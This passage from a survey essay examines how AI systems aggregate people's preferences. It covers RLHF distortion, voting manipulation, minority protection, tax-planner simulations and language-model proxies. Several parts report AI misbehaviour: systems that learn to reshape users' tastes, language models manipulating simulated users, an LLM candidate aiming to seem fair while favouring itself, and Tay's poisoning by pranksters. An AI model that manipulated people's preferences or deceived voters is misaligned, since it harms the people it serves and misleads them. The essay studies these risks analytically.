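If 51 per cent of reliable labellers prefer X, this model gives X 51 per cent of the time, whereas a Borda count would always give X. The two accounts differ because Wojtowicz and colleagues sample the model's answers from the fitted probabilities, while Gölz and colleagues train it further towards the highest-scoring answer. In practice, RLHF usually falls between the two, because developers penalise a model for moving far from its starting point.

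### How large the losses can be

Gölz and colleagues worked out how much average utility these methods can lose. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β. In their basic case, the system can observe any number of users but only one comparison from each.

Their bound comes from the shape of the curve. Call the chance that a user picks one answer, minus the chance that she picks the other, her *margin* for it. If she prefers it by d units of utility, her margin is

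m(d) = 2 / (1 + exp(−βd)) − 1.

The curve is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is β/2, and then it flattens. A utility difference of 1 produces a margin of m(1), which is less than 1. The margin of an answer with utility u over one with utility v is therefore at most (β/2)u − m(1)v.

Now take a method whose answers no alternative beats on average. This is the aim of *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model as if it were playing against a rival that also tries to give the preferred answer. Let W be the average utility of its answers and W* the best possible average. Its average margin over the best policy is at least 0, because nothing beats it, and at most (β/2)W − m(1)W*. It follows that

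W* / W ≤ (β/2) / m(1).

This limit is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10. At β = 10, a user who prefers an answer by a tenth of the scale picks it 73 per cent of the time. The worst case gets worse as choices become more reliable, because it is harder to infer from them how much people care.

No method can guarantee a smaller loss from one comparison per user. An example with β = 10 shows why. One user in 21 has utility 1 for answer A and 0 for every other answer, while the other 20 have utility 0 for A and 0.01 for every other answer. For each group of 21, A yields a total utility of 1, five times the 0.2 from any other answer. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because its one supporter nearly always picks it and the rest are close to indifferent. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The data therefore look like coin tosses, and if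 there are many answers, the system has almost no chance of finding A.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least (β/2)/m(1) | At least (β/2)/m(1) |
| Nash learning | (β/2)/m(1) | (β/2)/m(1) |
| RLHF | At least about β when β is large; at most the square of (β/2)/m(1) | Can grow exponentially with β |

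RLHF's exponential loss arises when comparisons are concentrated on certain pairs and training can't move the model far from its starting point. Suppose most users love C, find A just tolerable and have no use for B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. A almost never wins, but B wins whenever a member of the minority is judging, which can be enough to give B a higher score than A. If the starting model hardly ever produces C, and training can't change it much, the choice is between A and B. RLHF then picks B, even though most users prefer A.

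This example needs comparisons that differ greatly from what the starting model would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be as large when the comparisons come from that model's own answers, as they often do. They extend their warning to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between two anonymous models. Its rankings depend on which models it pairs, and it pairs new and highly ranked ones more often.

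### Alternatives to a single score

Nash learning has the best guarantee, and it handles cycles by using a lottery. If A, B and C are the only splits of the 12 coins, it chooses each a third of the time, and every player gets four coins on average. A fixed split of four coins each would lose to any of the three. The lottery gives training a stable point to converge to, although Pásztor and colleagues point out that each side learns against an opponent that keeps changing, which can prevent convergence.

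They propose giving the two sides different roles. A *leader* model answers first, and a *follower* model sees that answer and tries to improve on it. When preferences form a cycle, the follower gives whichever answer beats the last one. In the example with three equal groups, a user who asks three times is certain to see her favourite answer, whereas three draws of the Nash lottery give her a 70 per cent chance. In tests on a small language model, with another model as the judge, the follower's answers scored about 59 per cent against those of a Nash-trained model. This helps someone who can reject an answer and ask again, but not a group that must share one tax rule.

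A group can also do badly even when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance. The groups may overlap, so training a separate model for each doesn't solve the problem, since a user who is both a teacher and a pensioner can receive only one answer. The method instead keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from her single comparison.

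Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. In the group with the highest distortion, average distortion was 1.08, meaning that the best single lottery for that group would have been 8 per cent better than what it got. Under ordinary Nash learning, it would have been 28 per cent better. The gain depends on giving different people different things, which a chatbot can do but a rule for dividing a common fund can't, because it has to be the same for everyone.

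### Protecting minorities from the majority

When one outcome has to serve everyone, 51 per cent of voters can win every time. Tacchetti and colleagues warn of this "tyranny of the majority" in systems that learn from votes. Koster and colleagues consider the problem less serious in the investment game, where the outvoted minority is the richest player. For other settings, they suggest building protection for minorities into the training objective, much as laws protect them from elected governments.

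Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this with *welfare floors*. The system maximises total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a set minimum. Because welfare in their model is a weighted sum, this is the same as maximising the total after giving extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below their floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on 2,387 people's choices between language-model responses. Maximising total welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than choosing between the responses at random would have. Floors on individual welfare removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for the loss, because satisfying them greatly reduced everyone else's welfare. Floors also require a separate estimate of each person's preferences, and somebody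 has to decide how high to set them. The researchers acknowledge that this gives power to whoever decides, but note that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm without anyone stating how.

*Proportionality* gives a minority influence in line with its size. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a case where people are almost equally divided between two answers. Both RLHF and Nash learning always give the slightly more popular answer, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result. Kim and colleagues instead require the probability of each answer to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also limit how much any group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

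Random dictatorship satisfies both requirements perfectly, but a system can't run it from pairwise comparisons alone, because they don't show how many people rank each option first. Suppose half of a population ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and B is nobody's favourite. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then A is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the comparisons and choose probabilities that suit all of them.

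A proportional rule takes account of how many people hold a preference, but not how strongly they hold it. With the proposal that costs 49 people ten coins each, the chance of approval would be 51 per cent and the average loss would be 224 coins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion of random dictatorship has no upper limit, because a few people may care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose. Losses were limited in the four sets of real preferences they tested, which did not show this pattern. Proportional lotteries also suit repeated decisions better than one-off ones. A chatbot answers so many requests that a large minority will often get the answer it prefers, but in a one-off decision the losers of the draw get nothing.

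The strictest remedy is to require everyone's consent. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) assumes that each person has a private minimum standard. The system proposes options or lotteries, and people say only whether they accept each one, until the system finds something everyone accepts or proves that nothing qualifies. Suppose each player in the 12-coin game insists on an average of at least four coins. None of A, B and C is acceptable to everyone on its own, but drawing one of them at random is. If each player insists on five, no lottery can work, because the three players would need 15 coins in total.

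This approach avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, since each person judges only by her own standard. It is practical mainly for small groups. Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to the number of people. They have in mind settings such as the release of a high-stakes AI system, which any one of several reviewers can block. Maximizing the number of acceptances instead is computationally hard, even for a system that already knows everyone's preferences.

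Requiring unanimity lets any one person block a change, even if no one else is happy with things as they are. It also rewards people for overstating their standards. A player who would settle for four coins can claim to need five, and she will get five if the other two players would each accept 3.5.

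## Theory of manipulation by participants and by the system

A player who claims to need five coins when she would accept four is misstating her preferences to get a better outcome, and nearly all voting rules can be exploited in the same way. In the earlier Borda count, B beat A by seven points to six. If one of the three people who ranked A first pretends to like B least, B loses a point and ties with A. If two of them pretend, A wins. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for this kind of strategic misreporting, though it adds that there are reasons to find it undesirable.

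### What Gibbard proved

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, showed that no system of points or rounds can prevent voters from sometimes gaining by misreporting their preferences. Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins.

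The theorem shows that some voter could gain from an insincere ballot in some situation. It doesn't show how common those situations are, and a voter who wants to exploit one usually has to guess how the others will vote.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the result to rules that choose the outcome by lottery. Every such rule that is strategy-proof is equivalent to drawing at random from a set of simple rules. Under each of these, either only one person can affect the outcome or only two options can win.

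For the three ways of splitting 12 coins, a designer could draw two splits at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by voting insincerely, because a vote between two splits affects nothing else, and each split wins a third of the time. With a longer list, however, the draw may produce two options that everyone dislikes. When there are three or more options, random dictatorship is the only rule under which nobody gains by voting insincerely and the winner is never an option that every voter ranks below some alternative.

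### Why a vote between two rules is safe

Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof. A vote affects the outcome only when the other votes are close to evenly split, and then it helps the option it is cast for, so no voter can gain by voting for the option she likes less.

In the Democratic AI experiments, Koster and colleagues replayed each redistribution rule with a probability equal to its share of the four players' votes. Each vote raised the chosen rule's probability by 25 percentage points, whatever the other three players did. Under majority rule, a player who expects to lose three to one might as well vote at random. Here an insincere vote always reduced the chance of playing under her preferred rule by that amount, and Koster and colleagues write that there was "no opportunity to vote strategically".

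This lottery is the same as drawing one of the four ballots and following it, so it is a random dictatorship. It would have stayed safe from manipulation with three or more rules on the ballot, as long as the players voted only once.

### How safety fails over a sequence of votes

Suppose three players are choosing between the coin splits A (7, 5, 0), B (0, 7, 5) and C (5, 0, 7), where the numbers are the coins for players 1, 2 and 3. They vote between A and B first, then between the winner and C. If everyone votes sincerely, B beats A and C then beats B, which leaves player 2 with nothing.

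She can do better by voting for A in the first round, although she prefers B. A then wins that round with her vote and player 1's, and beats C with the same two votes, so she ends up with 5 coins. Player 3, who would have had 7, gets nothing and can't prevent it.

The voting was not safe even though each vote was between two options, because three splits could still win when it began. Player 2's first vote decided which of the other two C would face. B was going to lose to C, so voting for B would make C win.

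Replacing majority rule with the vote-share lottery in both rounds doesn't solve this. If A reaches the second round, it beats C two times in three, which is worth 3.3 coins to player 2 on average, compared with 2.3 if B does, since B beats C only one time in three. Voting insincerely for A in the first round therefore still raises her expected income, though only slightly, from 2.7 coins to 3.

Whoever sets the order of the votes has even more power. When everyone votes sincerely, the split that enters last always wins, so the organiser can make any of the three win.

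### Participants who know that their votes train the mechanism

Training on votes is also sequential, because today's votes affect which rules people will vote on tomorrow. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know this may try to sway the final policy. They add that the finished mechanism is not guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour either, and that it may be possible to train a participant to disrupt it.

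The players in the Democratic AI experiments had little reason to manipulate the system. Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part repeatedly, so hardly anyone could expect to be subject to the rule that their votes helped to train. If a town trained its own tax rule, its residents would have to live under the result, which would give them a reason to manipulate it. A single resident's vote would hardly matter among thousands, but people with a shared interest, such as landlords, could agree on how to vote.

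Participants could also manipulate the training through their contributions. Virtual players learn from records of these, so head players who want a better deal could hold back their coins during recording. The virtual head players would then stop giving unless the rule paid them well, and the network would learn to pay them well. Such a strike would be hard to distinguish from honest dislike of the current rule.

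People who compare answers for RLHF can also try to steer the result, so Tacchetti and colleagues seem wrong to say that this problem has no direct parallel in language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. One cares only about one feature of an answer, say accuracy, and the other only about a second feature, say warmth. Answer X has 0.5 units of each, and answer Y has 0.75 units of accuracy and no warmth. A system that maximises total value chooses X, because its total is 1 and Y's is 0.75.

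Now suppose the first rater answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes accuracy. Her apparent dislike cancels the other rater's liking, and the system chooses Y. Her benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make an existing method of this kind choose almost worthless answers, however many honest raters there are.

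### Making people pay for their influence

One defence is to charge each person for the loss her report causes everyone else, as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms do. These generalise the second-price auction. Suppose faster internet is worth £100 more to Dan than a new sofa, while the sofa is worth £60 more to Cleo than the internet. The mechanism chooses the internet, and Dan pays £60, the amount Cleo loses because he took part. If Cleo claims £110 to get the sofa, she has to pay £100 for a gain worth £60 to her.

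Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply here because this approach doesn't allow for every possible preference. It assumes that everyone wants money and that each person's gains can be measured in money.

Dan's £60 has to leave the flat because, if Cleo received his payment, she would claim £99 in order to collect that amount. VCG mechanisms therefore tend to leave a surplus that the participants can't keep. Tacchetti and colleagues describe neural networks that learn to return as much of this surplus as possible without giving anyone a reason to lie.

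Collusion is another weakness. If Cleo had an ally in the flat and each of them claimed £1,000 for the sofa, the sofa would win and neither would pay, because either claim alone would have been enough. Payments also give more influence to people with more money, which makes them a poor way to measure need. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for collecting feedback on AI systems.

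### Taking the median

Another defence is to use a rule whose result doesn't change when people exaggerate. Suppose that five people in an office want the temperature to be 18, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees. If the thermostat uses the average of their answers, the last person can get her 25 degrees by asking for 46. If it uses the median, which is 20, she can ask for any number above 20 without changing the result. She could move the median only by asking for less than 20, which would make the office colder. This defence works if each person has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it.

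Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF. They assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, then takes the median weight on each feature across raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, it computes a range of plausible medians and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across that range.

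The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons also have to cover every policy that a lie could bring about, whereas covering the best policy is enough for ordinary learning.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. For example, it must be able to make an answer warmer without making it less accurate. Under this assumption, a complicated choice breaks into separate votes on whether to have more or less of each feature, and the sign of the median weight gives the majority's answer. The guarantee works because each vote has only two options. The assumption fails in the example with the dishonest rater, who benefited from lying because more accuracy meant less warmth.

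Without such assumptions, ensuring honesty can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's results to prove that with k raters, any strategy-proof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For example, ten people might each have a different favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to anybody else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to each of them. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, but a dictator, whether fixed or drawn by lot, picks their own favourite, which has a total value of 1.

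Even when its assumptions hold, the median method needs a lot of data. One part of the bound on its welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep this part constant. The other part shrinks as raters join, on the assumption that the median approaches the average. This holds if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if 51 per cent slightly want more of a feature and 49 per cent badly want less of it. In that case the method, like majority rule, ignores how strongly people feel.

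Wojtowicz and colleagues get exact strategy-proofness from a similar decomposition. Their system puts each request to its own vote and counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating doesn't help. Random dictatorship is a special case, and a single model can reproduce its average effects. In their framework, even ordinary pooled RLHF is strategy-proof if every rater is perfectly consistent and the model reproduces the raters' choices in proportion. Real raters are inconsistent, so they can manipulate the result. Somebody who slightly prefers an answer and would normally pick it 60 per cent of the time can increase its share by picking it every time.

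### Rewarding raters for being right

A platform that can check people's answers later can give more weight to people who have been accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that asks drivers how likely a road is to be congested and later compares their answers with sensor data. After each round, the service multiplies each driver's weight by 1 − α × (the driver's average squared error), where α is a small number.

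The squared error is what makes honesty pay. If a driver believes that the probability of congestion is p and reports q, the error she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that awards a weight of 1 for an answer within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A driver who believes that congestion is 60 per cent likely expects a weight of 0.3 if she says so, but 0.6 if she claims to be 80 per cent sure.

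Under this rule, the platform's average error per round approaches that of the best single driver over time. The median's error may not, because one driver who is always right can't move the median far if the others are usually wrong.

The method depends on having a right answer to check against. A sensor can show whether a road was congested, but nothing comparable shows whether a tax is fair. A platform could use the majority's opinion instead, but Hao and Duan show that one common way of doing so rewards people for agreeing with the majority, whatever they actually think.

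They also assume that drivers care only about their weight. But a resident who wants traffic sent away from her street could report honestly for months to build up a high weight, then use that weight to back a false claim that her street is jammed.

### Letting people live with what they demonstrate

The last defence makes participants worse off if they lie, without charging a fee. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a person whose goals it has to infer from what she does. Both act to achieve her goals, so she has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise their total welfare. Each person now has a reason to act as if she cared about some things more than she does, and Gibbard's theorems apply, with demonstrations in place of votes. In one of the paper's simulations,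 a person did best by demonstrating honestly when paired with one partner and by misleading the robot when paired with another.

In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show how to find such a misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation can't be relied on to prevent manipulation. They propose that the robot learn from actions that matter to the person who takes them. Suppose that each outcome is worth a whole number from 0 to M to her, and that the direct result of her own action counts β times as much as the robot's later choice. A demonstration with a worse direct result loses her at least β, and she can gain at most M through the robot, so honesty is always best if β is greater than M.

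Participants also have less reason to lie when a smaller share of what they receive depends on the group's result. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so she does better by lying. If she also receives whatever she votes for, and it counts as much as the group's result, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, across all possible values that add up to 1, this change reduces the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

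Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters took less than 24 hours to train it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for offensive messages.

This protection weakens as a system spreads. A person may demonstrate a task ten times and then live with the robot's version for years, so the demonstrations become a small part of what she has at stake. Honest demonstrations also reveal too little about people's preferences. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it.

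### When the system changes what people want

All these defences protect the system from people who misreport their preferences. They don't stop the system from changing people's preferences, because everyone may then report sincerely. For example, if the system needs player 3 to approve the split of 12 coins that gives her nothing, it could find a better split or convince her that she deserves nothing. Convincing her would satisfy a unanimity rule just as well and take no coins from the other two.

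The usual model of a learning system adds up a person's rewards over time and treats her preferences as fixed. If they can change, the sum becomes

r(x₁; θ₁) + r(x₂; θ₂) + … + r(x_T; θ_T),

where xₜ is what the system gives her at time t and θₜ describes her preferences at that time. Since x₁ can affect θ₂, the system has two ways to increase the sum. It can give her more of what she wants, or it can lead her to want things that are easier to provide. Nobody has to intend the second. Training reinforces whatever raises the total, and language models have learned to manipulate simulated users in this way.

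Suppose Farah rates her news feed once a week. She gives local news 6 out of 10 and celebrity gossip 3. After two weeks of gossip, her tastes would change, and she would rate gossip 9 and local news 2. The table shows the scores for ten weeks of each kind of feed under different versions of her preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Ten weeks of local news | Ten weeks of gossip |
|---|---|---|
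| Farah's at the start | 60 | 30 |
| Farah's in each week | 60 | 78 |
| Farah's after two weeks of gossip | 20 | 90 |

A system that maximises Farah's actual ratings chooses gossip, because eight very good weeks outweigh two poor ones. She would have objected at the start, but by the end she would be glad of the change.

Her original preferences can't always be the standard, because a system that always deferred to them would never let her acquire a taste for anything. If the gossip were replaced with a physics course that she finds dull until she begins to understand it, her ratings could be exactly the same. Most people would call the first case manipulation and the second education, so ratings alone can't distinguish the two.

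Using her later preferences is worse, since the system would have helped to shape the preferences it is judged by. A third possibility is to compare her with the person she would have become without the system. This fits the common idea that manipulation diverts people from their own path, but nobody can observe that path. Friends, advertisers and rival feeds would also have influenced her along the way, and there is no obvious reason to treat those influences as neutral. Even a feed that shows posts in the order they arrive would affect her tastes.

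Designers can also shorten the system's horizon. If it considers only the current week's rating, it picks local news every time, because 6 is higher than 3 and later gains don't count. This removes the reward for gradually reshaping her tastes. It doesn't prevent influence that works immediately, such as flattery, and it stops the system from offering the physics course. The company may also reintroduce the longer horizon without noticing, if it tests several versions of the feed and keeps the one with the best ratings after three months.

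*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the problem a general form by extending the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function can change over time and respond to what the system does. It then compares eight definitions of what it would mean for the system to serve her well. Each definition either leaves the system with a reason to influence her in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be useful. A better definition may exist, but these eight are the obvious candidates.

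A designer can judge influence on beliefs somewhat more easily than influence on tastes. If Farah rates a feed highly because it has persuaded her of something false, the designer can check her belief against the facts, without relying on her earlier or later opinion. The same applies to a mediator that wins a group's endorsement by leaving out what a proposal would cost. Some influence on beliefs is plainly useful. For example, Democratic AI's learned rule overpaid generous players, which may have helped them see sooner that giving was profitable. Selective emphasis is harder to judge, because a system can mislead people using only accurate statements.

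A designer could ask Farah in advance which changes in her tastes she would welcome. She might agree to the physics course and refuse the gossip, which would distinguish two cases that her ratings can't. Her answer would still come from her original preferences, though, and she may be unable to judge a subject she has never studied.

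## Simulated participants and software agents that represent people

Some researchers train mechanisms on simulated people because they can't, for example, change a country's income tax a million times to see how real people respond. Others use simulated people to test software that answers questions or makes arrangements on someone's behalf. The results depend on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones, which researchers have seldom checked. Of the projects described here, only the oldest, a tax planner from 2020, included a test with real players.

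### A tax planner with a fixed objective

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained a neural network, the planner, to set income tax in a small simulated world. Four workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some are more skilled and earn more per house. A game has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the period the workers share the revenue equally. The workers don't vote on the rates, and the planner is trained to maximise total income multiplied by equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient.

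The workers are neural networks too, and each learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with labour. Training is unstable because a worker that has adapted to one set of tax rates soon faces another. A worker may also learn to do nothing if the effort of its first, unskilled attempts lowers its utility more than the income raises it. A revised version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), describes how the researchers gradually introduced taxes and the utility penalty for labour. They also began with highly random tax rates, so that the workers learned to respond to all kinds of taxes before the planner began improving its own.

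In the 2020 simulations, the planner scored 16 per cent higher than the next-best method, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered total income by 11 per cent.

The comparison with Saez's formula somewhat favoured the planner, which had been trained on the measure used to compare them. The researchers had set up the formula for a different goal, which gives more weight to people with lower incomes. In 2021 they trained a planner for a goal closer to that one, and it outperformed the formula by 8 per cent. They also tested a planner in a much simpler economy, where everyone makes a single decision and Saez's formula gives the best rates in theory. The planner arrived at nearly the same rates without being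 given the formula, which is good evidence that the training method works.

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the tax is half of the first 100 coins a worker earns in a period and a fifth of anything above that. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays only 70. The most skilled worker learned to alternate between high and low incomes in this way, but the planner still outscored its rivals.

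Zheng and colleagues then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, to play in groups of four for real money. The AI's tax rates did about as well as Saez's on income times equality, and their advantage was statistically significant only against having no taxes. On a second measure, which gives more weight to poorer players, they beat all the alternatives. Results varied a lot between games, partly because some players blocked others' access to resources or trapped them in corners of the map, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

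The researchers also changed the game for the human players. They removed trading because they couldn't design a usable screen for it, and they lowered the income brackets by a factor of three because people earned less than the simulated workers. They picked one fixed set of tax rates from several that had done well in simulation, so the test provides little evidence about a planner that adjusts taxes as it goes.

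The 2021 version leaves out the experiments with people. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include one of the planner's designers, call the results of those experiments "somewhat equivocal" in a footnote. They also note that the planner's tax rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for some lower earners, which few governments would consider. They write that simulation can explore policies no country has tried, but that its results are only as believable as its model of people. In Democratic AI, people preferred the learned rule to one trained on rational players, which is a reason for caution.

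Simulations can point to the same principle as experiments with people. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a planner for a population in which each simulated person belongs to several overlapping resource pools. Cooperation collapsed under equal sharing. Sharing in proportion to contributions kept about half of the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The planner got nearly everyone to cooperate and lowered the coefficient to about 0.3.

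For networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, Oin and colleagues condensed the planner's policy into a rule that depends on how much of the resource there is. This resembles the interpolating rule that worked with real players and the field of flowers, but the agreement is only modest support because they built on that earlier work. For uneven networks, they propose a rule that depends on how well connected each person is. They tested this rule only in simulation.

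### Simulated workers who vote

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, built a similar tax simulation in which language models play the workers. Each of up to 100 workers has a short biography and a skill level based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old founder who feels that high taxes punish success, and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The workers repeatedly choose how many hours to work. Another language model plays the planner, which can change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points once per tax year.

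The models improve during the simulation without being retrained, because their prompts include a record of what they tried earlier and how well it went. The planner therefore has to leave each set of rates in place long enough for the workers to adjust. It reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare with eight steps in a tax year, and 90 per cent with 128 steps.

The planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, with more weight on those who earn less. In the main version, a language model also judges from each worker's biography whether that worker would be satisfied with the taxes. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a mismatch in a single tax bracket halves a worker's utility.

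Welfare under the planner was 93 per cent higher than under US federal tax rates. The paper's abstract says the planner also improved on Saez's approach, but the Saez-based rates did better in both comparisons the paper reports. In the main one, welfare under those rates was 114 per cent higher than under the US rates. Karten and colleagues note that they found the Saez-based rates by refining the planner's solution, so this result is partly due to the planner.

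The 93 per cent is hard to interpret because a worker's utility can double when the worker goes from dissatisfied to satisfied. Much of the gain may therefore have come from workers approving of the taxes rather than from extra money or leisure. That approval is a language model's prediction of what a founder or a teacher would think.

In another version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to replace the planner with a challenger. These votes decide who sets the rule, whereas the votes in Democratic AI were used to train it. The candidates publish their proposed tax rates and their reasoning. One sample candidate planned to keep its own gains high "while sounding fair to the median voter".

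In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third got about 25 per cent less utility than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won. Karten and colleagues suggest that this turnover can outperform a fixed tax policy because it keeps trying new policies.

The paper describes the three-worker run as a textbook case of majority exploitation that nobody had programmed. But language models are trained on text that includes descriptions of such cases, so a model playing a voter may be repeating what people have written about voters. The run therefore adds little to the theory of majority voting and is weak evidence about people.

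### Proxies that answer questions for a person

A language model can also act for a particular person, who describes what she wants and lets the model answer an allocation system's questions. This is most useful when there are too many options to rank. A student choosing five courses out of 25 has 53,130 combinations to consider, and how much she wants one course may depend on which others she gets.

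Some business schools assign courses with a program called Course Match. Students score each course on a form and mark pairs of courses that they particularly want, or don't want, to take together, but they often make mistakes. A newer version also asks them to choose between pairs of timetables, which is easier but becomes tiring. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose for the student. The student fills in the form and writes a description of her preferences, which the model uses to answer about 300 comparisons.

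In simulations, the resulting timetables were worth 19.3 per cent more to students than timetables based on the form alone. When the simulated students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14.2 per cent. The proxy therefore did at least as well without students having to answer those questions, although only about 72 per cent of its answers were right. The proxy reasoned step by step before answering. Without this reasoning, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent and the gain was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also used a training method that tolerates wrong answers. With the standard method, the gain was only 8.3 per cent.

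To find out how much accuracy matters, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the proxy with a program that made random errors at a chosen rate.

| Correct answers | Change in value compared with the form alone | Cases in which the student did better |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

A proxy that is right 55 per cent of the time is worse than no proxy. The language model gained less at 72 per cent accuracy than the program did at 70 per cent, which suggests that the model's errors were not random. Random errors tend to cancel out over 300 answers, but repeated errors about the same preference do not. The researchers noticed, for example, that the model handled numerical trade-offs poorly.

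About a quarter of the simulated students got a worse timetable with the proxy than with the form alone. The test conditions were also favourable to the proxy in some ways. Courses had unlimited places, so students never competed for them, and a language model wrote the students' descriptions from a full list of their preferences. Real students may forget to mention something or not know what they want. The benefit also depends on how many mistakes students make on the form. When the simulated students made about half as many, the gain fell to about 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

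In auctions, a proxy's mistakes can cost the bidder money. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, simulated auctions of six items, such as jams or electric scooters, which bidders can combine into 64 bundles (counting the empty one). A conventional proxy, which asks what particular bundles are worth, needed ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75 per cent of the best possible total value. A language model that also guessed the value of bundles it hadn't asked about needed four, or two when it began with an open question about the bidder's preferences.

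If the proxy guesses too high, the bidder may pay more than a bundle is worth to her. Huang and colleagues therefore cut every guess by a quarter. They also built a hybrid that switches to conventional questions after ten rounds and gradually phases out its guesses. The hybrid quickly learned roughly what bidders wanted, but it needed about ten more exchanges than the conventional proxy to learn their exact values.

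The same language model played the proxies and all 27 bidders, which may have made the bidders' preferences unusually easy for the proxies to guess. This is less of a concern for Soumalias and colleagues' results, which were just as good when one company's model wrote the descriptions and another's answered the questions.

Huang and colleagues also assumed that bidders tell their proxies the truth. They suggest that free text might discourage manipulation because bidders would find it hard to work out a profitable lie. Free text would also make it hard for a designer to prove that nobody can gain by lying.

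### One agent for everyone or one for each person

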